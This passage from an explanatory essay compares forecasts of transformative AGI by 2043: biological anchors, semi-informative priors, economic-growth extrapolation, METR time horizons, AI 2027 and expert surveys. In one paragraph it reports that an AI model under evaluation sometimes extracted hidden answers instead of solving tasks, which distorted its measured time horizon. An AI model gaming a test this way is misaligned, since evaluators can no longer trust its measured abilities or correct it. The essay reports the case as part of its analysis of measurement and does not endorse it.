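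- The gap closes after about 19 years, around 2044, when the training run would cost about $180 billion.

The same inputs give a date for every anchor. Spending reaches its limit in about 2047 and grows by 3% a year after that, which delays the dates for the last two anchors.

| Anchor | Median FLOP needed | Weight | Affordable in about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 2025 |
| Short horizon (up to 17 minutes) | 10^32 | 15% or 20% | 2036 |
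| Genome | 10^33 | 10% | 2039 |
| Medium horizon (up to 12 days) | 3×10^34 | 30% | 2044 |
| Long horizon (up to 32 years) | 10^37 | 20% or 15% | 2053 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 2070 |

(Summaries of the report disagree about which of the short and long horizons gets 20%.)

For each year, Cotra's full model calculates the chance that a developer can afford the computing power needed, using a probability distribution around each median estimate of that need. It gives 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052, which she rounded to 2050. Her estimate for 2036 was about 15%, so linear interpolation between 2036 and 2050 gives about 31% by 2043. When she released the report in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she warned that the numbers were "very much in flux".

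Christiano's objection to the ten steps doesn't apply to this method, because the trends add together. A developer with twice the budget can manage with chips that are half as good. But the method leaves out much of what Allyn-Feuer and Sanders require, including robots and the absence of wars. It also estimates when somebody could first pay for the training, which is earlier than when the training is done. Applying Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 38% chance of escaping derailment would cut Cotra's 31% to 12%. The two forecasts also start from estimates of the brain's computation that differ by a factor of 100,000. At 1.13 doublings a year, that difference alone amounts to about 15 years.

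### Changing the inputs

Two years later Cotra moved her median to 2040. In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she explained that she had previously pictured a model able to do almost everything a remote worker can. She now thought a model that could automate most of AI research would be enough, since this would soon lead to AI with the remaining abilities. This is an easier target, and she thought AI could probably learn it with short horizons. Progress on several tests had also been faster than forecast. Slow sales of language models were a small reason to expect a later date.

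Her new odds were 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, which implies a little over 50% by 2043. Commenters noticed that her yearly odds fell steeply after 2040. She replied that budgets can grow very fast only while they are small, so if the spending boom ends without transformative AI, the chance of getting it in any later year is lower.

Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, would have entered his essay *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* in the Future Fund's contest. The essay keeps the structure of Cotra's model and changes the inputs. Hobbhahn assumes that better algorithms halve the computation needed every 1.3 to 1.6 years, and that transformative AI needs about a third of the brain's computation per second, where Cotra had assumed ten times the brain's. He also removes most of the weight from the evolution and genome anchors.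 His median fell to 2036, even though he expected chips to improve slightly more slowly than Cotra did. In the simplified calculation, changing only the assumption about algorithms moves the medium-horizon date from 2044 to 2038.

Hobbhahn allowed up to four more years for somebody to build the model and for it to affect the economy. His personal median, which also allowed for wars, pandemics and things he hadn't thought of, was about 2041. In December 2023 he moved his median for AGI to 2030 or earlier.

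Cotra's model gives later dates with other forecasters' inputs. Hadshar ran it with predictions that superforecasters had made in a 2022 tournament. The superforecasters expected the price of computation to halve every 4.1 years and spending on the largest training run to double only every 8.4 years. With these inputs, the median moved to about 2090 and the probability of transformative AI by 2050 fell to 20%. But some of the inputs were soon out of date. The superforecasters thought the most expensive run by the end of 2024 would cost $35 million, and by 2023 Epoch AI estimated that a developer had already spent more. Cotra's figure for 2025, $1 billion, was more than ten times the highest cost Epoch AI had found by 2023.

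### Are brains and evolution the right yardsticks?

Yudkowsky rejected the anchors altogether. He argued that nobody could have predicted when the aeroplane would be invented by measuring how much energy a bird uses, and he expected researchers to find new methods that would make the calculation irrelevant. He thought AI would arrive sooner than Cotra's dates, since people would be looking for such methods all along.

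Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard but still found the report useful for showing roughly how early and how late transformative AI could plausibly come. He argued that if even a method as wasteful as evolution becomes affordable this century, a forecaster needs a strong reason to expect AI to take longer. That bound is looser than it looks because, as *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* points out, evolution also needed an environment, and simulating one might take as much computation as simulating the creatures in it.

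The medians run from 10^28 to 10^41 FLOP, so a critic could also say that the model puts almost no limits on the quantity it depends on. In *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, the economist David Roodman mainly criticized this "ecumenical" approach of combining the anchors. If the anchors were several noisy measurements of one quantity, combining them should give a narrower range than any of them alone. Cotra instead treats them as rival hypotheses, most of which must be wrong, and averaging is the right way to combine rival hypotheses.

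A wide range of possible computing requirements also becomes a much narrower range of dates, because affordable computation grows exponentially. In the simplified calculation, each tenfold increase takes about three years until spending reaches its limit, and all thirteen orders of magnitude take about 45 years. This makes 0.4% by 2043 look very low, but choosing between 15% and 50% depends on the weights, which Cotra set by judgement.

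### Training runs in 2026

Cotra's inputs imply a training run in 2026 that costs $1.3 billion and uses about 6.6×10^27 FLOP. Anthropic's Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP, at least 66 times less. At the 2023 rental price, 10^26 FLOP costs about $70 million. Other developers have probably trained larger models, but the comparison suggests that some of the best AI of 2026 came from far smaller runs than she projected. Money was not the obstacle, since four technology companies together expected to invest over $700 billion that year.

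Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander, compares the growth rates projected in Bio Anchors with Epoch AI's measurements. Training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms was projected to grow 3.6-fold a year but grew 10.7-fold. The main error was in algorithmic efficiency, which tripled every year instead of rising by about 30%.

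That error arose because Cotra relied mostly on a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed for a fixed score had halved every 16 months, and then lengthened the halving time. She reasoned that researchers can optimise directly for a narrow test but not for transformative AI. Later work found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, so she should have shortened the halving time instead. She had written that she spent the least time on this part of the model.

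If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year from 2020, a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to about 7×10^28 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Cotra's inputs give 2.6×10^28, so effective computing power is nearly three times what she projected. It is far higher still if efficiency grew sixfold each year, as Ho and colleagues estimate. Developers have also passed the lifetime anchor's median without producing transformative AI. Most of that anchor's 5% weight should therefore move to the later anchors, though this hardly changes the total probability.

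If growth continues from 7×10^28 at 10.7-fold a year, developers would pass the medium-horizon anchor's median in 2031 or 2032, more than a decade earlier than in the simplified calculation. The training run would take about 10^29 FLOP, which would cost $70 billion at 2023 prices and much less on newer chips. Alexander reports a similar result from John Crox, who put measured growth rates into Davidson's later takeoff model and got 2030.

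Alexander counts it as a success for the method that the corrected date matches what many people in the field now expect. That is weak support, because those people follow the same trends. The record shows that computation and efficiency grow predictably enough to extrapolate, but not whether 3×10^34 FLOP is anywhere near the right amount. As Hobbhahn had pointed out, Cotra's model used single values for the growth of prices and algorithms. This made its forecast overconfident, with less than 10% given to dates that many forecasters now consider likely.

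### Each year as a trial

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) works out what someone should believe about when AGI will arrive if they had been isolated since AI research began in 1956 and had heard only how much effort people were putting in and that they had not yet succeeded. Davidson defines AGI as AI that can do virtually any mental task, but not necessarily physical ones, as well as any person and at no greater cost.

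Davidson starts from Laplace's rule of succession, which Laplace illustrated with the sunrise. Someone who has seen the sun rise N times without fail, and knows nothing else, should give it a chance of (N + 1)/(N + 2) of rising tomorrow. Davidson counts 64 years without AGI, so the chance that the next year also passes without it is 65/66. The chance of 16 such years in a row is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81, or about 80%, which leaves about a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

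The trouble with this rule is that it would have given AGI a 50% chance in the very first year. Davidson replaces the 50% with a lower *first-trial probability*. In the simplest version:

chance of AGI next year = 1 ÷ (years of failure so far + 1 ÷ first-trial probability)

To choose the number, he considers how often comparable projects succeed, such as ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He favours odds between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. Extending his formula to the contest's deadline gives the last column here:

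| First-trial probability | Research began | By end of 2036 | By end of 2042 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 1956 | 20% | 25% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1956 | 1% | 2% |
| 1 in 300 | 1956 | 4% | 6% |
| 1 in 100 | 1956 | 9% | 12% |
| 1 in 100 | 2000 | 12% | 16% |

A later starting date raises the odds because there are fewer failures to count. Other measures of effort raise them further. Defining a trial as a fixed percentage increase in the computation used for AI raises the middle estimate for 2036 from 4% to 15%, because computation is growing so fast that the coming years contain unusually many trials. Davidson combined these versions, assigned a 10% chance to AGI being impossible, and estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%. His estimate for 2060 is about 13%, so the estimate for 2043 would be about 9%.

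Critics object that AI research isn't a series of separate attempts with a fixed chance of success. Davidson agrees, but argues that modelling it this way is only a convenient way to produce a reasonable spread of dates, and that the inputs determine the result. He concedes a lot with this defence, because the most important input is a guess about which other technologies resemble AGI.

The method is more useful for testing very low forecasts. The formula above gives 0.4% by 2043 only if the first-trial probability is about 1 in 5,400, and Davidson thinks anything below 1 in 3,000 is hard to justify. Someone who started with odds that low in 1956 would have expected AGI to probably take thousands of years. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders could reply that they are forecasting something much harder, which includes robots and worldwide deployment. They also use evidence about chips and brains that Davidson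 deliberately ignores, but that evidence needs to be strong to support a forecast so far below his range.

### Extrapolating economic growth

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, used even less information about AI. He fitted a curve to estimates of the world's economic output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Over that period, growth sped up as the economy got larger, probably because more people and more wealth produced more ideas. A quantity that grows this way becomes infinite at a definite date. In Roodman's model, which includes random shocks, that date is 2047, give or take 16 years.

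Infinite output is impossible, so the useful result is the date when growth would become explosive. Karnofsky gives a range of 2043 to 2065 for that date. Davidson's *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* reports that the model gives a 50% chance that growth will reach at least 30% a year by 2043.

Roodman cites a cautionary example from 1960, when Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar curve to population and jokingly predicted that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked eight years later and then halved. Roodman's model also fails to predict the 19th-century boom, and growth since 1990 has been slower than it predicts.

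Davidson's explanation is that richer societies used to have more children, who had more ideas, which made societies richer still, and that this loop has broken. AI could restore it, because a richer economy could build more AI researchers. But then the date of the growth explosion depends on when AI can do research, which can't be inferred from the past 12,000 years of economic history. Roodman's result is therefore poor evidence for any particular decade, though it is a good answer to the claim that the economy can never change so fast.

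### From separate methods to one number

In 2021, Karnofsky drew on all three reports to estimate a more than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and about a 50% chance by 2060. A straight line between those estimates gives about 22% by 2043, close to the 20% that Beckstead announced in 2022.

One entry in the 2023 contest combined forecasts from Carlsmith, Cotra, Karnofsky and Davidson. It scaled them to 2043, which gave 21.9%, 58.3%, 13.5% and 8.2% respectively. With a weight of 40% on Carlsmith and 20% on each of the others, the average was 24.8%. The entry then lowered this to about 14%, with a range of 7% to 21%, mainly because cheap human labour weakens the incentive to automate and because AI still struggled with physical tasks such as cutting hair.

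The scaling is crude because it extends Cotra's 50% by 2040 in a straight line to 58.3% by 2043, although her own figures imply about 53%. A larger problem is that all four forecasters worked for Open Philanthropy, the funder that was asking the question. Karnofsky relied heavily on Cotra's report for his estimate, and Davidson thanked the other three for comments on his. Their rough agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among four independent forecasters would be.

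## How do forecasts based on recent AI progress reach dates near 2030?

Most forecasters who give dates near 2030 start from what AI can already do, fit a trend, and extend it to a level of ability they consider decisive. Cotra's biological anchors depend instead on a guess about how much computation transformative AI needs. The best measurements of AI ability are of software work, so trend-based forecasts are stronger on when AI will automate programming than on when it will do everything else.

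### Timing AI against people

METR's *time horizon* is the most widely used of these trends. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), METR assembled 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as identifying which of four files is a script, take a person a few seconds. One of the harder ones, a 30-fold speedup of a program that tests trading strategies, takes about eight hours.

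METR paid skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and timed more than 800 attempts, 2,529 hours in all. The length of a task is the average time of the people who succeeded (a geometric mean, which limits the influence of very slow attempts). For 21 tasks the researchers had to estimate it. AI models then tried each task about eight times, and METR fitted a curve to each model's results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ horizon)^β)

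The chance of success is 50% when the task is as long as the horizon, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, which models usually finish much faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

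Horizons grew from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, doubling every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240). METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the set to 228 tasks and found a doubling time of 196 days over the whole period, 131 days since 2023, and 89 days since 2024.

### From twelve hours to a month

When Kwa and colleagues extended the trend, it reached tasks that take a working month, or 167 hours, in mid-2029. New employees often start to be useful after about a month, so an AI that can do tasks that long might also be able to learn the background of a job.

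Progress has since been faster than that forecast. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. Reaching a horizon of one working month, which is 14 times as long, would take 3.8 more doublings. That would take about two years, until early 2028, if each doubling takes 196 days, or eleven months, until January 2027, if each takes 89 days.

Few employers would accept work that fails half the time. Kwa and colleagues found that the tasks a model completes 80% of the time are four to six times shorter than those it completes 50% of the time. If the gap is fivefold, β is about 0.86, and the 99% horizon on the same curve is about 200 times shorter than the 50% horizon.

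| Success rate on month-long tasks | Doublings needed after February 2026 | Date if horizons double every 196 days | Date if they double every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.8 | Early 2028 | January 2027 |
| 80% | 6.1 | Mid-2029 | August 2027 |
| 99% | 11.5 | Spring 2032 | Late 2028 |

The bottom row is much less certain than the others. METR has not measured 99% horizons, because that would take many more short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

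*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) uses a simpler model, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a human. If this agent succeeds at half of all 12-hour tasks, it succeeds at 80% of tasks just under four hours long and 99% of ten-minute tasks. Its 99% horizon is therefore about 70 times shorter than its 50% horizon, rather than 200 times shorter.

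Opus 4.6's 50% horizon was about ten times its 80% horizon, which adds one more doubling to the 80% row. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, notes that the two horizons had previously grown at the same rate. One explanation in the discussion is that noise has inflated the recent 50% figures.

Every date in the table is more than ten years before 2043, so the required success rate matters less to the contest's question than whether the trend continues and whether it applies outside software.

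### The tests are running out

The 12-hour figure is very uncertain, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein said, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," according to Understanding AI. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left few failures from which to estimate its limit. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. In May 2026 it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

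Cheating makes a model's time horizon even harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model sometimes extracted hidden answers instead of solving the task. Its horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Month-long tasks were four doublings away by the lowest figure and already within the model's horizon by the highest. METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust.

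The growth rate is more certain than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size equals 1.2 doublings and would move the dates in the table by roughly four to eight months.

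Some doublings may be harder than others, though. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of task length. They found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The 89-day doubling time starts with models whose horizons were only a few minutes, so some of the early doublings were probably easy. This is a reason to give more weight to the slower column of the table.

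### AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*. This month-by-month scenario describes a fictional company whose AI becomes a better programmer than any person in early 2027. The AI speeds up the company's research until it can do the research itself, and it designs successors that far surpass people by around the end of that year. The forecast relies on this feedback loop as well as the trend in coding.

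In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland explained that the scenario's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, and that adding detail makes any scenario less likely to come true as written. The scenario therefore did not claim that all this would probably happen by 2027. Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder was 2030. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that worked on the timing model, expected one to take about three times as long as the other forecasters did.

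The sharpest criticism came from the blogger titotal. Much of *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* concerns the assumption that horizons might grow *superexponentially*, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time. Infinitely many doublings then take 6 ÷ 0.1, or 60 months. The horizon becomes infinite within five years whether it starts at one second or one hour, so the forecast depends almost entirely on the assumed curve rather than on the measured horizon.

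One argument for a curve of this kind is that if AI eventually equals people at tasks of every length, its horizon will have no upper limit, and steady doubling would never get it there. A person who can manage a one-year project can probably manage a two-year one, so later doublings may require fewer new skills. This makes some acceleration plausible, but it doesn't show when the acceleration would start or how strong it would be.

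METR found that an exponential fitted the results up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that becomes infinite. But *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that several growth curves still fit the measurements, and curves that look alike so far can diverge widely by 2030.

Kokotajlo and Lifland paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes, but still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility. *The practical value of flawed models* is a largely sympathetic response to titotal's critique. It defends using imperfect models, though its author had also set the chance of superexponential growth to about zero when trying the simulation.

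The successor to that simulation, the AI Futures Model, had the same weakness. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing only the parameter that controls how quickly doublings get easier could move the date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has 8 parameters instead of 33 and doesn't use time horizons. It predicts near-complete automation of AI research, a later event than automated coding, around 2032.

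### Three routes to an automated coder

The AI Futures Project now forecasts when AI will reach the *Automated Coder* milestone, the point at which the leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. The forecasters' medians for this milestone have moved both earlier and later. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. By April 2026 they had moved earlier, to mid-2028 and mid-2030, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

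In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added two methods that don't need a time horizon. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue to a level its forecasters associate with automated coding. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no benefit, so the method assumes uplift minus 1 grows exponentially.

Kokotajlo's median estimates were that current uplift is 2, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028.

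The starting uplift is hard to measure, as METR's experiments with programmers showed, but the result doesn't depend on it very strongly. If the uplift is only 1.04, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound, the date moves to spring 2030. If the uplift is 2 but the doubling time is ten months, the date moves to early 2030. With both pessimistic figures, an uplift of 1.04 and a doubling time of ten months, the date is early 2034.

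The three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for more confidence. The agreement is a weak reason, because the same few people chose the inputs for all three and acknowledged that they might have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. Co-author Brendan Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was overconfident and lowered it to 60%. He also lowered the chance by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

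All these forecasts assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. They leave out the laws, treaties and voluntary pauses that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders counted as derailments, so their probabilities are higher than the same forecasters would give for the real world.

### What laboratory leaders predict

Leaders of the largest AI companies have given dates at least as early. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. In October 2025, Sam Altman said OpenAI aimed to have a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, put the chance of AGI by 2030 at about 50%.

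These people see new models months before the public does, but they also have a financial interest in the answer, because their companies raise large sums from investors who hope to own a share of AGI. Anthropic recently sold shares to the public. Altman's date is also a target, and a company may choose an early target to motivate its staff.

Anthropic's forecast has the earliest date of the three. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tried to define the forecast precisely enough to score, and gave it about a 6% chance. By December 2026, AI had solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics, which is Nobel-level work or better in one field. But in November the best models still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its own employees, so AI would have to improve a great deal within a few months to match the best people in *most* fields by early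 2027.

### How the forecasts did in 2026

Forecasters who extended the trends have mostly been right about the pace of progress in software, though some were too cautious. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40 hours. In March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this forecast already looked much too conservative, because Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours.

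AI has also completed some projects that take people weeks. According to *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line toolkit for analysing biological data without seeing the original code, which Epoch AI believed would take an engineer weeks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents could finish software projects of this length when progress was easy to check, but were much weaker when a task required strategic judgement.

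The AI Futures Project compared *AI 2027* with actual events and concluded that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. At 75%, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. The comparison mostly covers measurable trends, and the scenario was less accurate on politics. In the scenario, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but the forecasters found no sign of that.

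The Epoch Capabilities Index is useful here because it doesn't depend on one set of tasks. It estimates the difficulty of many tests and the ability of many models together, so it can compare two models that took different tests if results from other models link those tests. Its disadvantage is that a point on the index has no everyday meaning, as Nguyen and Fithian note, and no score corresponds to AGI.

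In August 2026, the AI Futures Model started from a score of 161 and assumed growth of 15 points a year. In November, Epoch AI reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174. At the assumed rate, that 13-point gain would have taken more than ten months, but it took about three. A single model can beat the trend by luck, but GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched the score within days.

AI improved even faster at mathematics. When the hardest level of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of research-level problems, opened in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch declared the level *saturated*, meaning that its scores no longer separated the best models. But mathematics is one of the easiest subjects to train AI on, because a computer can check most answers, and a saturated test can't measure how much further the models have improved.

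### From software to other work

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that the tasks used to measure the time horizon are unrealistic. METR agrees that they are "cleaner" than most real work, with clear instructions, automatic scoring and no interaction with colleagues. Kwa and colleagues rated the tasks on 16 kinds of messiness and found that models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved at about the same rate on both.

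The people METR timed also knew little about the projects beforehand. On problems from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and AI performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict. At that ratio, a 12-hour horizon covers work that an experienced employee would finish in 40 minutes to two and a half hours.

METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work. If horizons grow at the same rate in every kind of work, these gaps delay automation but don't prevent it. A horizon 1,000 times shorter is ten doublings behind, or two and a half to five and a half years at the two rates in the table. Even on that work, a month-long horizon would then arrive by about 2033.

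The assumption of equal growth is the weakest part of this argument, because much of the recent progress came from training on work that a computer can check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's first results on a new set of much longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models had continued to improve exponentially at some tasks but remained weaker at those that need judgement. METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A time horizon measured on software tasks also provides no direct evidence about how well AI can do nursing or plumbing.

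The dates near 2030 therefore refer to quite different events:

| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, 2025 | AI completes half of month-long software tasks | Mid-2029 |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median mid-2028 |
| Lifland, April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median mid-2030 |
| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030 |
| METR, February 2026 | AI does 99% of AI research | About 2032 |
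| Anthropic, March 2025 | AI matches Nobel Prize winners in most fields | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| Altman, October 2025 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 |
| Hassabis, 2025 | AGI | 50% by 2030 |

These dates are for milestones that come before transformative AGI, which must also do physical work, cost less than $25 an hour and be in use throughout the economy. If an Automated Coder arrived in 2030, 13 years would remain to meet those requirements. The AI Futures Project expects the remaining steps to go quickly because AI would take over research, including research on chips and robots. A reader who accepts its dates for coding but expects factories and experiments to keep their present pace could still reasonably put the probability of transformative AGI by 2043 well below 50%, though a figure near 0.4% would be hard to justify.

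## What do surveys and forecasting tournaments say?

Most of the forecasts discussed so far come from individuals or small teams, many of whom have read and relied on each other's work. Surveys and tournaments cover many more people, including AI researchers, economists and experienced forecasters with no theory of their own about brains or chips. Their answers imply a probability of transformative AGI by 2043 anywhere from about 6% to more than 50%, and much of that spread comes from how organisers worded the questions.

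### Every task or every job

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, first surveyed machine learning researchers in 2016. It contacted 1,634 people who had published at two leading conferences, and 352 replied. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the results. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports two larger surveys, from 2022 and October 2023.

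Some respondents estimated when machines working without human help could beat people on both quality and cost at every *task*, and others when machines could do so in every *occupation*. Both groups had to judge what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

| Survey | Replies | Even chance for all tasks | Even chance for all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
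| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date by which AI could do all tasks barely changed over six years, then became 13 years earlier in just over a year, a period that included the release of ChatGPT.

An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. The forecast dates for the two should therefore be close together, but they are 69 to 104 years apart. Grace and colleagues don't know why. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to estimate automation dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then name a job likely to be among the last automated. This may have drawn their attention to the jobs that are hardest to automate.

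Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. A straight line between the 10% and 50% dates of the 2023 survey gives 42% by 2043 for all tasks and 13% for all occupations. Multiplying 42% by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 38% chance of avoiding derailment gives 16%, so worries about disruption could explain most of the gap between the two 2043 figures. They don't explain the 69-year gap between the 50% dates well, because few wars or depressions would delay a technology for that long.

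A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. Half of the respondents gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed periods, such as 20 years. In 2023, the first group's answers put the 50% chance for all tasks at 2040, and the second group's put it at 2057. The contest's question uses the second format, since it fixes the date and asks for a probability.

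Only 15% of the researchers contacted for the 2023 survey replied. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that researchers who weren't worried about AI had been less likely to open the survey. AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that respondents were paid, and that 95% of those who started the survey finished it. People who had studied in Asia were less likely than average to reply and expected AI earlier, so correcting for that bias would make the forecasts earlier.

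Enthusiasts probably didn't dominate the results either, since only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. But this also means most were giving a quick opinion on a question outside their own research. AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024, and the *FAQ* described its results as "coming soon".

### Four months of argument

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts, argued about them in teams and revised them. The tournament ended on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT came out. The organisers paid prizes for persuasive reasoning. Since nobody can soon check a forecast for 2100, they also rewarded people for predicting what other skilled forecasters would say. This encourages careful thought, but also staying close to the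 consensus.

Forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) estimated the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists by 2030, 2050 and 2100. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports median forecasts of 1%, 21% and 75% from the superforecasters. The experts' medians were 3%, 46% and 85%, though at most 15 experts answered and only five of them specialised in AI. Interpolating linearly between the 2030 and 2050 figures gives 14% by 2043 for the superforecasters and 31% for the experts.

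Forecasters who expected AGI sooner cited rapid recent progress, steady gains from training larger models, and the possibility that war would start an AI arms race. Others replied that a few years of rapid progress were a poor basis for predicting the next fifty, and that training larger models might stop bringing gains without new breakthroughs. One argument for later dates was that we may live in a simulation in which nobody can build AGI.

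The tournament did not bring superforecasters and experts together on AI, where they disagreed more than on any other subject. The superforecasters' median date for "advanced AI", which had to pass a two-hour conversation test and several other tests, was 2060, and the experts' was 2046. The superforecasters mostly persuaded each other, as the spread of their estimates shrank by 38% during the tournament, while the spread among the nine AI specialists grew by 35%.

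In a follow-up survey that used the Future Fund's definition of AGI, the superforecasters gave it only a 13% chance by 2070, and the experts gave it 25%. If the superforecasters' probability rises in a straight line from zero in 2022, it reaches about 6% by 2043, which is the closest any of these groups' forecasts comes to 0.4%. Sanders took part in the tournament and won about $4,200, according to *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*.

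The follow-up answers are hard to trust, however. The superforecasters gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, but only a 3% chance that it would do so before 2100. About 26% of them thought AGI by 2070 was at least as likely as not, yet 38% agreed that it would arise by 2072. The survey offered no reward for accuracy, and some people probably answered quickly.

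### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By the time of Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The AI results were well above what most participants had expected:

| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | AI experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
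| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the mathematics olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each of the four outcomes two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. All four depended on the same unexpected improvement in language models, so a factor of about three in favour of the experts' view of AI progress is more realistic than the factor of about 65 that four independent events would give.

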